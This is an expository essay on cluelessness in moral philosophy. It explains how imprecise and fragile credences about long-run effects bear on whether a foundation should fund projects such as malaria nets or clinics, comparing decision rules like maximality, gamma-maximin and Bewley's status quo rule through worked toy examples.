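# Complex cluelessness and fragile credences as reasons not to fund a project

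## What cluelessness is and how it could stop a grant

In moral philosophy and decision theory, cluelessness is being unable to tell whether an act will make things better or worse when all its effects are counted, including those centuries away. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right. It has since become a practical worry for charitable donors, especially in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar.

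Suppose a charity asks a foundation for money to run clinics in a poor rural district. Good trials show that clinics of this kind prevent illness and death within a few years, but the foundation has no settled view of what happens after that. Healthier children may earn more, and the district may prosper for generations. But a government that sees foreigners running the clinics may never build a health service of its own. The near-term benefit is therefore well supported, while the *sign* of the grant, meaning whether its total effect is better or worse than that of not paying, is unknown. This could be a good reason to turn the proposal down only if the unknown effects bear on the decision and the foundation's rule of choice lets them tip it towards refusal.

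### Lenman's bandit

The best-known argument that unknown effects swamp the known ones comes from James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Derek Shiller reproduces its central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If all consequences count, sparing her was a catastrophe, and neither Richard nor anyone else could have known it.

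The mechanism is ordinary reproduction, and Hitler only makes the example vivid. Anything that changes who has children with whom, or which sperm reaches which egg, changes who exists in the next generation. Those people change who exists in the one after, and on Shiller's reconstruction the number of changes at least doubles each time. A very small act can start this. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts from the example of helping an old lady across a road. Both people then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to make it a different child. Whatever that child does in life that the other possible child would not have done is then a consequence of the crossing, and these consequences will usually matter much more than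 the crossing itself.

In 1903, G. E. Moore tentatively suggested that such effects diminish over time. Greaves replies that the number of altered identities grows with each generation. The good and bad surprises cancel only partly. Their total behaves like a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by the same amount at random, and the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps of size 1, that distance is about 80, far larger than a direct benefit of 1.

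Shiller's own reply compares chancy events to shuffling a deck. If you put the three of diamonds on top and shuffle properly, the chance of drawing it is the same as if it had started anywhere else. If enough genuinely chancy events lie between an act and the far future, they may work in the same way. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible, but perhaps it did not change the chance of somebody *like* Hitler. This depends on the laws of nature being chancy in the right way, which Shiller admits is unsettled. The reply also helps Richard more than the foundation, because shuffling removes the effect of where a card started but not the effect of adding cards to the deck. A programme that discourages a government from building hospitals may be like adding cards.

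### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves concedes to Lenman that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will turn out better, but she denies that this prevents people from choosing between them. They can compare the acts' expected values, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by their *credence* in it (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1) and adding up the results. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. If people give both stories equal credence, the possible dictators add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

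Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the visible benefit of an act be worth 1, and let its long-run effect be either +9 or −9. With credence *c* in the good outcome, the expected value is

1 + 9*c* − 9(1 − *c*) = 18*c* − 8.

At *c* = ½ this equals 1, the visible benefit alone. The nines cancel, as they would at any size. Greaves calls this condition *simple cluelessness*: one does not know the remote effects, but has no more reason to expect them to favour one option than the other.

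Lenman would object to the ½. It rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not separate, and the unrestricted principle contradicts itself. For example, someone is about to draw a book from an unseen shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the credence in red is ½. If they are the *n* possible colours, it is 1/*n*. Many philosophers have given up the principle for this reason, but Greaves thinks they give up too much. Someone who refused all such reasoning could not assign ½ to heads on an unfamiliar coin. They would also have no grounds for trusting a doctor about a test result, because the statistics behind medical trials start from similar flat priors. She concludes that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody can yet state it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*,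 holds that the principle has no independent defence but reaches a similar conclusion, because practical reasoning cannot do without it. That seems enough to justify using it for the old lady.

The clinics are another matter. Greaves reserves the name *complex cluelessness* for a choice between two acts, A and B, that meets three conditions:

1. There are reasons to expect A's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than B's, as a systematic tendency.
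2. There are also reasons to expect the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the one set of reasons against the other.

"Unforeseeable" is used loosely here to include effects that people can imagine and argue about but cannot predict with any confidence. One argument for paying for the clinics is that healthy children learn more and build richer communities. On the other side, Greaves mentions Emily Clough's (2015) concern that outside money for front-line health care may make a government less inclined to provide it and citizens less inclined to demand it. The first argument is about schooling and wages and the second is about politics. They are too different for any sensible version of the indifference principle to justify a credence of exactly ½ just because there are decent arguments on both sides. Greaves's main example, a donation for malaria nets, has the same structure, with population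 size as the disputed effect.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness does not hold up. The old lady who is helped across the road may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger. They may grow up more generous as a result, and one of them may join the effective altruism movement and start giving to charities whose long-run effects are a textbook case of complex cluelessness. It is hard to think of an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb makes her grandchildren more generous. One such link anywhere in the causal chain is enough to break the symmetry between helping and not helping, and Yim expects social scientists to keep finding more of them.

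Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, keeps the distinction but makes it less sharp. He points out that exact symmetry never held, since helping the lady obviously raises the chance of befriending her. On his version, cluelessness is simple when there is no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of either act would systematically be *substantially* better. He attributes the difference to how sensitive the causal link is to other details. In the typical simple case, the link holds only because a vast number of those details are just as they are, as when a traffic delay leads two future parents to meet. In the typical complex case, it holds across many circumstances, much as a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather.

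This description is sensible, but the arithmetic supports it less than one might hope. If we replace the 9 in the sum above with a million, the long-run term outweighs the visible benefit as soon as *c* falls below 0.4999995. A grandmother's story could quite possibly move a credence by half a millionth, and if some equally faint consideration points the other way, nobody knows which is stronger. So Yim has a point, and a word like "substantially" doesn't answer it. A funder can still leave the old lady's case open, because everyone counts the clinics as a complex case.

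### Imprecise credences and fragile ones

The statement "it is unclear how to weigh the reasons" can describe two different conditions, and much of the confusion about grants comes from treating them as the same.

One possibility is that the evidence supports no single value of *c*. Greaves explores this reading. An *imprecise credence* is a belief state that one represents by a set of probability functions instead of one, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called that set the *representor*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* offers the image of a committee, in which each member holds a complete and precise set of opinions and the person's own belief state is the committee as a whole. On the clinics, one member might put *c* at ⅔ and another at ⅓, with nothing in the evidence to convict either of a mistake. (Long-run effects that nobody has thought of at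 all, a condition called *unawareness*, are a further problem.)

Alternatively, the foundation may have a precise credence, but one that would change if it looked more closely. A credence is *resilient* if further evidence or thought is unlikely to change it much, and *fragile* if it is likely to. Friederich says that in complex cases, more evidence and reflection may completely reverse the verdict on what one ought to do. This describes fragility, which even a precise credence can have.

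The two properties vary independently:

| | Resilient | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Heads on a coin tossed 10,000 times, with 5,000 heads: ½ | Heads on a coin never tossed, which may be biased either way: ½ |
| **Imprecise** | A question no evidence will settle: will these clinics make the world better in the year 3000? | A question a week's reading would shift: do governments cut health budgets when charities open clinics? |

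If every possible bias of the untossed coin was equally likely beforehand, ten heads in a row raise the credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 11/12. For the coin with the long record, they raise it from 0.5 to only about 0.5005. In the bottom row, the reader of the budget studies might start the week with credences from 0.2 to 0.7 and finish with 0.1 to 0.3, which is lower but still imprecise. The credences about the year 3000 will not shift in this way. Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so an imprecise probability may stay imprecise however long one thinks.

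Not everyone would fill in the table this way. Some defenders of imprecise credences would move the untossed coin to the bottom row, because they think a total lack of evidence about its bias does not support ½ or any other single number. A commenter on the LessWrong question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would instead start with a single probability and a note on how sensitive it is to changes, and use sets of probabilities only if that failed. If it never fails, nothing belongs in the bottom row, and what looks like cluelessness is only fragility.

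A bet that pays 2 on heads has an expected value of 1 on either coin, so someone who goes by expected value and must accept or decline the bet now should treat the two coins alike. Fragility alone therefore gives the foundation no reason to think the grant is bad. It may give a reason to find out more before deciding, depending on the *value of information*, the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of now. Imprecision is a more serious problem, because when the functions in the representor rank the options differently, "maximise expected value" no longer determines what to do, and the foundation needs another rule.

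### Three rules and one grant

With the two committee members' figures, the formula gives the clinics an expected value of +4 at *c* = ⅔ and −2 at *c* = ⅓. Not paying has an expected value of 0 on both members' credence functions, by stipulation. We assume that these two functions make up the foundation's whole representor.

An orthodox Bayesian will insist that a rational foundation settles on one credence and acts on it. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. The break-even point is *c* = 4/9, or about 0.44, so a foundation that settles on 0.46 makes the grant and one that settles on 0.43 does not. The Bayesian answer is uncomfortable because nothing in the evidence favours one of these numbers over the other.

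*Maximality* permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. Paying is better than not paying on the optimistic function but worse on the pessimistic one, so the foundation may do either. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural generalisation of maximising expected value and tentatively traces it to Amartya Sen's 1970 work. Greaves discusses it as the "liberal" criterion.

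The *worst-case rule*, technically called gamma-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares it with maximality and several other criteria. The lowest expected value is −2 for paying for the clinics and 0 for not paying, so under this rule the foundation refuses the grant.

Under the economist Truman Bewley's *status quo rule*, one keeps to the default unless an alternative is better on every probability function. If the default is not to pay, the foundation again refuses the grant, because funding the clinics is better on only one of the two functions.

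Cluelessness can therefore stop a grant under either rule, but each rule has a drawback. The worst-case rule ignores the upside. If the +4 were +4,000 and the −2 were −0.01, the foundation would still have to refuse. The status quo rule depends on which option is the default, which seems irrelevant. Suppose the foundation signed a standing commitment last year, and the clinics will go ahead unless somebody cancels. Paying is now the default. On the optimistic function, cancelling is worth 0 and paying is worth +4. Cancelling is therefore not better on every function, so under the status quo rule the foundation keeps paying. (Under the worst-case rule it would cancel.) Nothing about the clinics or the evidence has changed. Anyone who uses the status quo rule to refuse a grant therefore needs to explain why not paying should be the default.

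Maximality is harder to interpret, because it permits both options without ranking them as equal. If two options are exactly equal, any small bonus to one makes it better. Suppose a second donor adds 0.1 to the value of the clinics, so that they come to +4.1 and −1.9. The functions still disagree about which option is better, so maximality still permits both. Decision theorists call two options *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equal.

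Greaves contrasts clueless donors with Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay. Sensible people in the ass's position would pick a bale without discomfort, but clueless donors feel uncomfortable, and she counts it against maximality that it treats the two cases alike. The strictest alternative she tries permits an act only if no other act does better on *any* credence function, which makes both funding the clinics and not funding them impermissible. Another makes it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She finds this one the most promising account of the discomfort, but it gives a foundation no guidance, and neither proposal favours refusing the grant over making it.

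### Three things called inaction

Assigning 0 to "not paying" ignores what the foundation does with the money. If it declines a proposal, it can spend the money on something else or hold it. People also use "inaction" to mean withholding judgement about the sign of the project's value, which is not a use of the money.

If the foundation would otherwise spend the money on another project, the relevant comparison is with that project, and a project of unknown sign can still be clearly better than the alternative. Suppose a rival charity would run the same clinics less well, and its value is 1 unit lower whatever the truth about the long run, at +3 on the optimistic function and −3 on the pessimistic one. Both charities are incomparable with doing nothing, but the first does better than the rival on both functions, so all three rules select it if the money has to go to one of the two. The long-run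 uncertainty is the same for both charities, so it cancels when they are compared. If the rival were an opera house, with long-run effects of quite another kind, the two projects might well be incomparable.

Holding the money is also worth 0 only by stipulation, since invested money has effects of its own and this year's patients go untreated. Holding differs from refusing because the foundation can decide again later, perhaps with better evidence or a better proposal to compare. Whether waiting is likely to help depends on the distinctions in the table. A foundation with a fragile credence may have a different credence in a year, but one with an imprecise and resilient credence will have the same two numbers and, unless something better has turned up, the same dilemma.

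Trustees can withhold judgement on whether the clinics will do good in the long run and still decide either way on the grant. Greaves says that under maximality, an agent in this position still has to choose, and must choose arbitrarily. She also describes donors who don't believe that keeping their money would have better consequences, but feel that they would need to be less clueless before making a real sacrifice. They therefore give nothing, or a good deal less than they otherwise might, as a hedge. Giving less reduces the stakes, but it doesn't tell the donor whether the grant's overall effect would be good or bad. With the toy numbers, half a grant is worth +2 or −1, so it is still incomparable with giving nothing under maximality, and the worst-case rule still forbids it.

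Greaves asks whether the unease deserves this much deference, but does not answer. Her three conditions also hold when a government decides whether to go to war, or a person decides whether to take a job or have a child. There are serious reasons on each side, and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people decide anyway, and we would think someone unwell if they could never act until they had finished weighing the reasons. Perhaps the donor's hesitation is excessive in the same way. Or perhaps it is reasonable, in which case the three conditions miss what makes giving different from these other decisions.

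## Choosing between bed nets and wishes for sick children

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) raises the same problem as the invented clinics example, but for two real charities. One is the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell ranks among the best in the world. It buys insecticide-treated bed nets for about $4.50 each, and local agencies in sub-Saharan Africa help to distribute them. The other is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States. One of these children, Miles Scott, finished treatment for leukaemia in 2013 and spent a day as "Batkid", helping an actor dressed as Batman to foil a staged bank robbery in San Francisco while thousands of people watched.

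Batkid's day cost about $105,000, but an average wish costs about $7,500, enough to buy more than 1,600 nets. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity needed between $757 and $3,197 to achieve something as good as preventing the death of a child under five. A donor could therefore achieve roughly two to ten such outcomes for the price of one wish.

The philosopher Peter Singer considers this an easy choice because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton hold that people who give, even if they have no duty to, must choose the charity that will help most unless they have a special tie to another. Mogensen answers that saving a life is better if all else is equal, but that all else is not equal here. In his view, a donor who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone's interests impartially, need not prefer either the nets or the wishes.

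### The argument and its side effects

Mogensen's argument has three premises:

1. Differences in expected value between acts come almost entirely from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's representor includes at least one probability function on which the wishes have the higher expected value.
3. The donor should choose by maximality.

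It follows directly from these that she need not prefer the nets. Mogensen's main task is to show that the evidence really is ambiguous, which he does by tracing the nets' side effects and their further consequences.

Mogensen starts with population. Saving children should add people, but parents who expect their children to live often have fewer of them, since they no longer need several to be sure of support in old age. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now reduces population growth. Many studies find that falling births offset the extra survivors, while others find that they do so only in part. The studies range from comparisons between countries to natural experiments, and each method has its own weaknesses. Mogensen refers readers to a 2014 review by David Roodman.

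Even a donor who knew whether the population would rise or fall would not know whether the change was good. A larger population puts more strain on land and wildlife. In 2007, a British parliamentary group warned that population growth was putting the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty, out of reach in the poorest countries. But larger populations have historically produced more inventions, if only because they contain more inventors. Philosophers also disagree about whether additional people with lives worth living make the world better simply by existing.

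The nets may affect economic growth too, because children who escape malaria may develop better, though economists disagree about how large this effect is and even whether it exists. Outside funding may also have the political side effects that Clough feared for front-line health care. All of these changes affect the environment and the pace of technology, which in turn very slightly affect the risk of human extinction.

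A very slight increase in the risk of extinction could outweigh the lives a donation saves. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes that an outcome's value is the total well-being in it. On a conservative projection of how many people will ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, one life is worth a change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the probability of extinction, so a donation that saves ten children does more harm than good in expectation if it raises that probability by more than 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody could detect or rule out a change that small.

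### How wide the representor must be

A donor could accept all of this and still prefer the nets. Even if her credences about population and growth are imprecise, the nets might have higher expected value on every credence function in her representor. Maximality would then require her to choose them over the wishes. Mogensen's conclusion depends on how much these functions differ, and he admits he cannot prove that they must differ enough.

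One difficulty is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes the spread. Roger White has formulated the idea that a credence should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. In James Joyce's counterexample, somebody draws a coin at random from an urn of coins that are black on one side and grey on the other. For every coin biased towards grey, the urn contains another equally biased towards black. The evidence leaves every bias open, but the right credence in grey is exactly ½. Even with a good theory, a donor might be unable to work out which functions belong in her representor, because people cannot always tell what their evidence is.

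Mogensen says that his argument "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition", but he thinks enough people share the intuition that the burden of proof falls on those who reject it. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a critical post, argues that he makes his own task harder by leaving out the deepest sources of uncertainty, such as what alien civilisations would do in humanity's absence and important considerations that nobody has thought of. Adding them might persuade some readers that the spread is wide, but it is hard to see how a consideration that nobody has thought of could count as evidence about bed nets in particular.

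It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof. Singer's readers have a strong intuition that nets are a better use of money than wishes, and Mogensen shares it. He writes that he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings but has trouble finding a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. He has shown that it is hard to keep both this intuition about which charity is better and an intuition about how spread out one's credences should be.

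### Two functions and a sure bonus

Invented figures show how little disagreement the argument needs. Let the unit of value be the prevention of one child's death. For $7,500, the nets have a near-term benefit of 2 and the wish has a benefit of 0.01. Suppose that the nets also have a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, and that any long-run effects of the wish cancel out. If *p* is the probability of the good long-run effect, the expected value of the nets is

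2 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 2,000*p* − 998.

Let the representor contain just two functions, with *p* at 0.52 on one and 0.48 on the other:

| Option | *p* = 0.52 | *p* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | +42 | −38 |
| Nets with a sure bonus of 1 | +43 | −37 |
| Wish | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

The credence functions differ by four percentage points, and they rank the nets and the wish in opposite orders. Under maximality, the donor may choose either.

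The second row adds to the nets a sure benefit worth half their whole near-term effect. This benefit must have no disputed long-run effects of its own, so it cannot be extra nets. The nets with the benefit are certainly better than the nets alone, but they are still incomparable with the wish, just as the second donor's 0.1 left the clinics incomparable with not paying. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls a lack of preference like this "insensitive to mild sweetening".

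In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 38.01 before maximality required choosing the nets. That makes GiveWell's work seem oddly irrelevant. Even if its most favourable estimate is right and the nets do 10 units of near-term good instead of 2, their expected values become +50 and −30, and they are still incomparable with the wish. A donor who set the long-run effects aside, an approach called *bracketing*, would again rank the nets above the wish.

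### Why an unknown sign does not require refusal

For a foundation considering only the nets, the relevant comparison is with the last row of the table. As with the clinics, the functions rank funding and refusing differently, so maximality gives the trustees no reason to prefer either.

This holds for any grant of unknown sign. If the functions disagree about whether funding the grant is better than refusing it, then funding is better on at least one of them, and maximality could require refusal only if refusing were better on all of them. Maximality therefore permits trustees to turn down a grant because they don't know its sign, but doesn't require them to. To show that they had to refuse, they would need the worst-case rule, the status quo rule or some reason unrelated to the sign.

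Mogensen points out that adding options can change what the rule permits. Here, adding Make-A-Wish makes keeping the money the only option the rule forbids, because a wish is better on both functions, if only by 0.01. The nets remain permissible despite their possible −38. This result assumes that a wish has no long-run effects that matter on balance, but it is still a useful warning to anyone who thinks of refusal as the cautious choice.

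Mogensen also considers a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is best on at least one function. With two options it agrees with maximality, but with more it can differ. Suppose the nets' worst effects come from population growth, and the foundation could also fund a family-planning programme worth −40 on the first function and +36 on the second. The nets are then best on the first function and family planning on the second. The wish is best on neither, so this rule forbids it, although maximality still permits it. Donors who want to avoid Mogensen's conclusion might like this rule, but he doubts that anyone can point to a family-planning programme with strong enough evidence and few enough side effects.

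He also prefers maximality because it allows a common pair of preferences that the stricter rule forbids. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense in terms of expected value only if the probability of black is below ⅓, and the second only if it is above ⅓, so the stricter rule doesn't allow both. Whether maximality's permissiveness is an advantage depends on whether one thinks such people are being reasonable.

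*Brief notes* objects that Mogensen never argues directly that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition. The objection is fair, since he claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out and that one should therefore avoid conclusions that conflict with it. But doubt about maximality may itself give a donor a reason to choose one option over the other. Suppose she is unsure whether to follow maximality or to settle on a single probability and maximise expected value. If her best single estimate of *p* is 0.51, maximality permits funding the nets and maximising expected value requires it, so the nets are permissible under both rules. If her estimate is 0.49, the same reasoning favours the wish.

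### A sure gain that the trustees may decline

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against the imprecise credences on which all this depends. He begins with a case in which they look sensible. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No statistics or symmetries suggest a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so it is natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

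Now suppose that someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. With bet A you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. If your credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, the expected values at the two ends are:

| | H at 10% | H at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +12.50 | −5 |
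| Bet B | −7.50 | +10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5. But each bet on its own is incomparable with declining it, so under maximality you may decline A and then B. Elga finds it absurd that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money could do this. He admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

A foundation could easily make the same mistake. Suppose H is the claim that faster population growth in poor countries is good in the long run, and that grants for family planning and child survival have the payoffs of bets A and B. Trustees who reject each grant because they can't tell whether it would do more good than harm give up a certain gain of 5 from funding both.

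The example counts most strongly against a rule that blocks a grant whenever it is unclear whether its overall effect is good or bad. Under Bewley's status quo rule, the foundation must turn down both proposals if they arrive separately, because neither is an improvement on every function, whether or not the other has been accepted. Trustees who follow the worst-case rule can avoid this outcome if they look ahead. If they accept the family-planning grant, they will want the other one too, since the pair is worth 5 on every function and the first grant alone could be worth −5. If they decline the first, they will also decline the second and end up with nothing, so they accept the first. Mogensen takes this reasoning from Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness*, which defends the worst-case rule against Elga.

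Elga considers and rejects several ways to repair more permissive rules like maximality. One is to bet as though one's credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it would be strange if it supported an exact price of $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Another is to say that declining bet A narrows one's credence to between 60% and 80%, so that one then accepts B. By the same logic, a person who happened to put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it was going to rain.

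A more promising repair is to say that someone who declines A should plan to accept B and then stick to the plan, or that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is fine. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has already declined A and is considering B. In another, she was never offered A. Accepting B would have exactly the same consequences in both, so he concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept it in one and leave it optional in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

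The reply is that past choices are relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sally's case seems less decisive because she has no preference between accepting and declining B, so she can let her earlier refusal settle the question without ever choosing something she likes less. Someone with precise credences who sticks to an old plan may have to act against her present preferences, which is much harder to defend. Trustees who review a year's grants together also let earlier decisions affect later ones, and this is generally considered reasonable.

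Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that one can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. This could work because bet A has a positive expected value whenever the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B whenever it is above 40%. It may be indeterminate which bet Sally should accept, but on every precise credence in her range, at least one bet has a positive expected value and she should not decline both.

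But suppose Elga is right that credences should be precise. An Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with him and therefore dismisses an argument that impartial altruism cannot justify preferring any action to any other, because that argument relies on imprecise credences. A donor with a precise credence will have a definite ranking of the nets and the wish, but Elga stresses that his conclusion does not tell people *which* precise credence to have, and it leaves open whether the same evidence permits several. If it does, one donor could have a credence of 0.52 and give to the malaria charity, and another could have a credence of 0.48 and pay for the wish, without either making a mistake. Elga's conclusion therefore does little to defend Singer's view that donors should prefer the nets.

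### Swapping down to a worse grant

Incomparability can also lead a funder, through steps that each look permissible, to a worse version of what it already had. Suppose the foundation has approved the nets with the bonus, worth +43 or −37. The trustees then switch to the wish, which is permissible because the two options are incomparable. Later they switch back to the nets, but the bonus has lapsed, so the nets are now worth +42 or −38, which is 1 less in either case.

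Philosophers call a sequence like this a *money pump*. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such sequences to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. One of its premises is that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available. Someone who thinks that Sally's earlier refusal matters will reject this premise too. The trustees can refuse to take the nets without the bonus because they already gave up the nets with it. Since they have no preference between the nets and the wish, they won't see staying with the wish as a loss.

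Under this answer, two foundations with the same beliefs, values and proposals may have to choose differently because of what each gave up last year. A new director would have to read the minutes to know which choices were open to her. That is awkward, but it hardly seems irrational, and most institutions already work somewhat like this.

### Two sealed grants

Hare's puzzle concerns a single choice, so one can't answer it by looking to the past. In a version for funders, a foundation must sign one of two grant agreements sealed in envelopes. One funds the nets and the other funds the wish, and a fair coin decided which went in the left envelope and which in the right. The agreement in the right envelope comes with a sure bonus of 1.

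| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Nets | Wish |
| Right envelope | Wish with bonus | Nets with bonus |

It seems obvious that the foundation should sign the right-hand agreement, since both envelopes offer an even chance of either grant and the right-hand one adds a bonus whichever it is. But if the trustees could look inside, they would have no preference. If the coin landed heads, they would be choosing between the nets and the wish with a bonus, and if it landed tails, between the wish and the nets with a bonus. They already know they would have no preference in either case, so it is unclear why they should have one now.

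Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limits of Kindness* discusses the two positions, which Hare calls *Deferentialism* and *Prospectism*. Under Deferentialism, you may defer to the judgement of your better-informed self, so you need not prefer either envelope. Hare favours Prospectism, which holds that you should take the envelope with the better prospects.

When the incomparability comes from imprecise credences, maximality gives the Prospectist answer. The left envelope's expected value is halfway between those of the nets and the wish, or +21.005 on the optimistic function and −18.995 on the pessimistic one. The right envelope's is +22.005 and −17.995. The right envelope is better on both functions, so the foundation must choose it. Its trustees then have a firm preference that they know they would lose on opening the envelopes, whatever they found inside. That is peculiar, but the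 alternative is to give up a free bonus.

### When the outcomes themselves are incomparable

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn Hare's puzzle into an argument against incomparability itself. (They later retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.) Their example is Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not change that. Suppose that a second person, Paul, could have the same two careers, and that a coin toss will settle both their futures:

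| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia a banker, Paul an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, Patricia slightly better off | Both bankers |

One of the two principles Tarsney and colleagues rely on is *Negative Dominance*, which holds that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. If the two careers are incomparable, then having one artist and one banker is incomparable with having two artists and with having two bankers. Lottery 2 therefore cannot be better than lottery 1.

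*Personal Good* holds, roughly, that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. In both lotteries each person has an even chance of either career, but the artist's life that Patricia might get is slightly better in lottery 2, so *Personal Good* implies that lottery 2 *is* better. Given some modest further assumptions, anyone who thinks the careers are incomparable must give up one of the principles.

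The paper suggests that defenders of incomparability should give up Negative Dominance, especially if they think of incomparability as disagreement among several complete rankings. A calculation shows why this is natural. Suppose that on one ranking an artist's life is worth 4 and a banker's 0, that on the other the values are reversed, and that Patricia's improvement adds 0.1 on both. Lottery 1 is worth 4 on each ranking however the coin lands. Lottery 2 is worth 8.1 and 0.1 on the two rankings if the coin lands heads, and 0 and 8 if it lands tails, which averages 4.05 on both. Neither outcome of lottery 2 is better than either outcome of lottery 1 on both rankings, but lottery 2 as a whole is better than lottery 1 on both. Maximality treats the sealed envelopes in the same way. But giving up Negative Dominance also means giving up Deferentialism, which several defenders of incomparability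 have endorsed.

The argument does not apply directly to a donor whose only problem is imprecise credence. Tarsney and colleagues compare lotteries with known probabilities, while this donor cannot say how likely the nets are to increase the population. She may still be able to rank every possible outcome, for example by total well-being. But some philosophers hold that adding a person to the world, at least with certain kinds of life, makes it neither better nor worse nor exactly as good, and Tarsney and colleagues extend their argument to this view. A donor who accepts it might be unable to say whether adding people to the world was an improvement even if she knew exactly how many people the nets would add and how their lives would go.

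## A donor who could think longer before giving

Mogensen's donor has to choose between the nets and the wish on the evidence she has. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis considers what she should do if she also has time to think. He imagines that he has read the evidence on the Against Malaria Foundation and is about to click "donate" when Mogensen stops him and explains what else the money might affect, such as population and economic growth.

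Lewis could reply that he has no idea about the long-run effects and will count them as zero. He considers this unwise, because the merits of the donation depend on those effects. He could also think for a few minutes and reply that, as far as he can tell, the good and bad effects exactly balance, though he is very unsure. He considers this unwise too, because he could keep thinking. He should act on the same guess if he had reached it after a thousand years of thought, or if a few minutes were all he had.

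### Fragility instead of imprecision

Lewis proposes that we face complex cluelessness when our credences about an act's long-run value are fragile and we have a reasonable prospect of improving them. In simple cluelessness, the credences are resilient. Clicking "donate" a second later might set off a hurricane, but nobody will ever discover how to prevent hurricanes with small hand movements, so there is no point in thinking about it. It is also very hard to tell whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future, but Lewis believes that people could make some progress on this question. If he spent an hour, a week or a decade on it, he would expect his estimate to change, although most of his uncertainty would remain.

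He can't know in advance which way the estimate will move. If he expected further thought to raise his credence from 0.6 to 0.7, he should already have raised it. A precise credence is an average of the credences he might hold later, weighted by how likely he is to reach each one, so he should act on it if he has to act now. Lewis says that if someone put a gun to his head and told him to choose between the two charities, he would choose the nets rather than flip a coin. His choice rests mostly on a guess that fewer child deaths and more growth in poor countries tend to make the long-run future better, and only a little on the trials of bed nets.

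Without the gun, he would think about the uncertainties with the highest product of scale and tractability. Scale is how much the answer affects the total value of the donation, and tractability is how much an hour's work would improve his guess. He believes effective altruists have put too much effort into estimating how many deaths a charity prevents and too little into harder questions that matter more.

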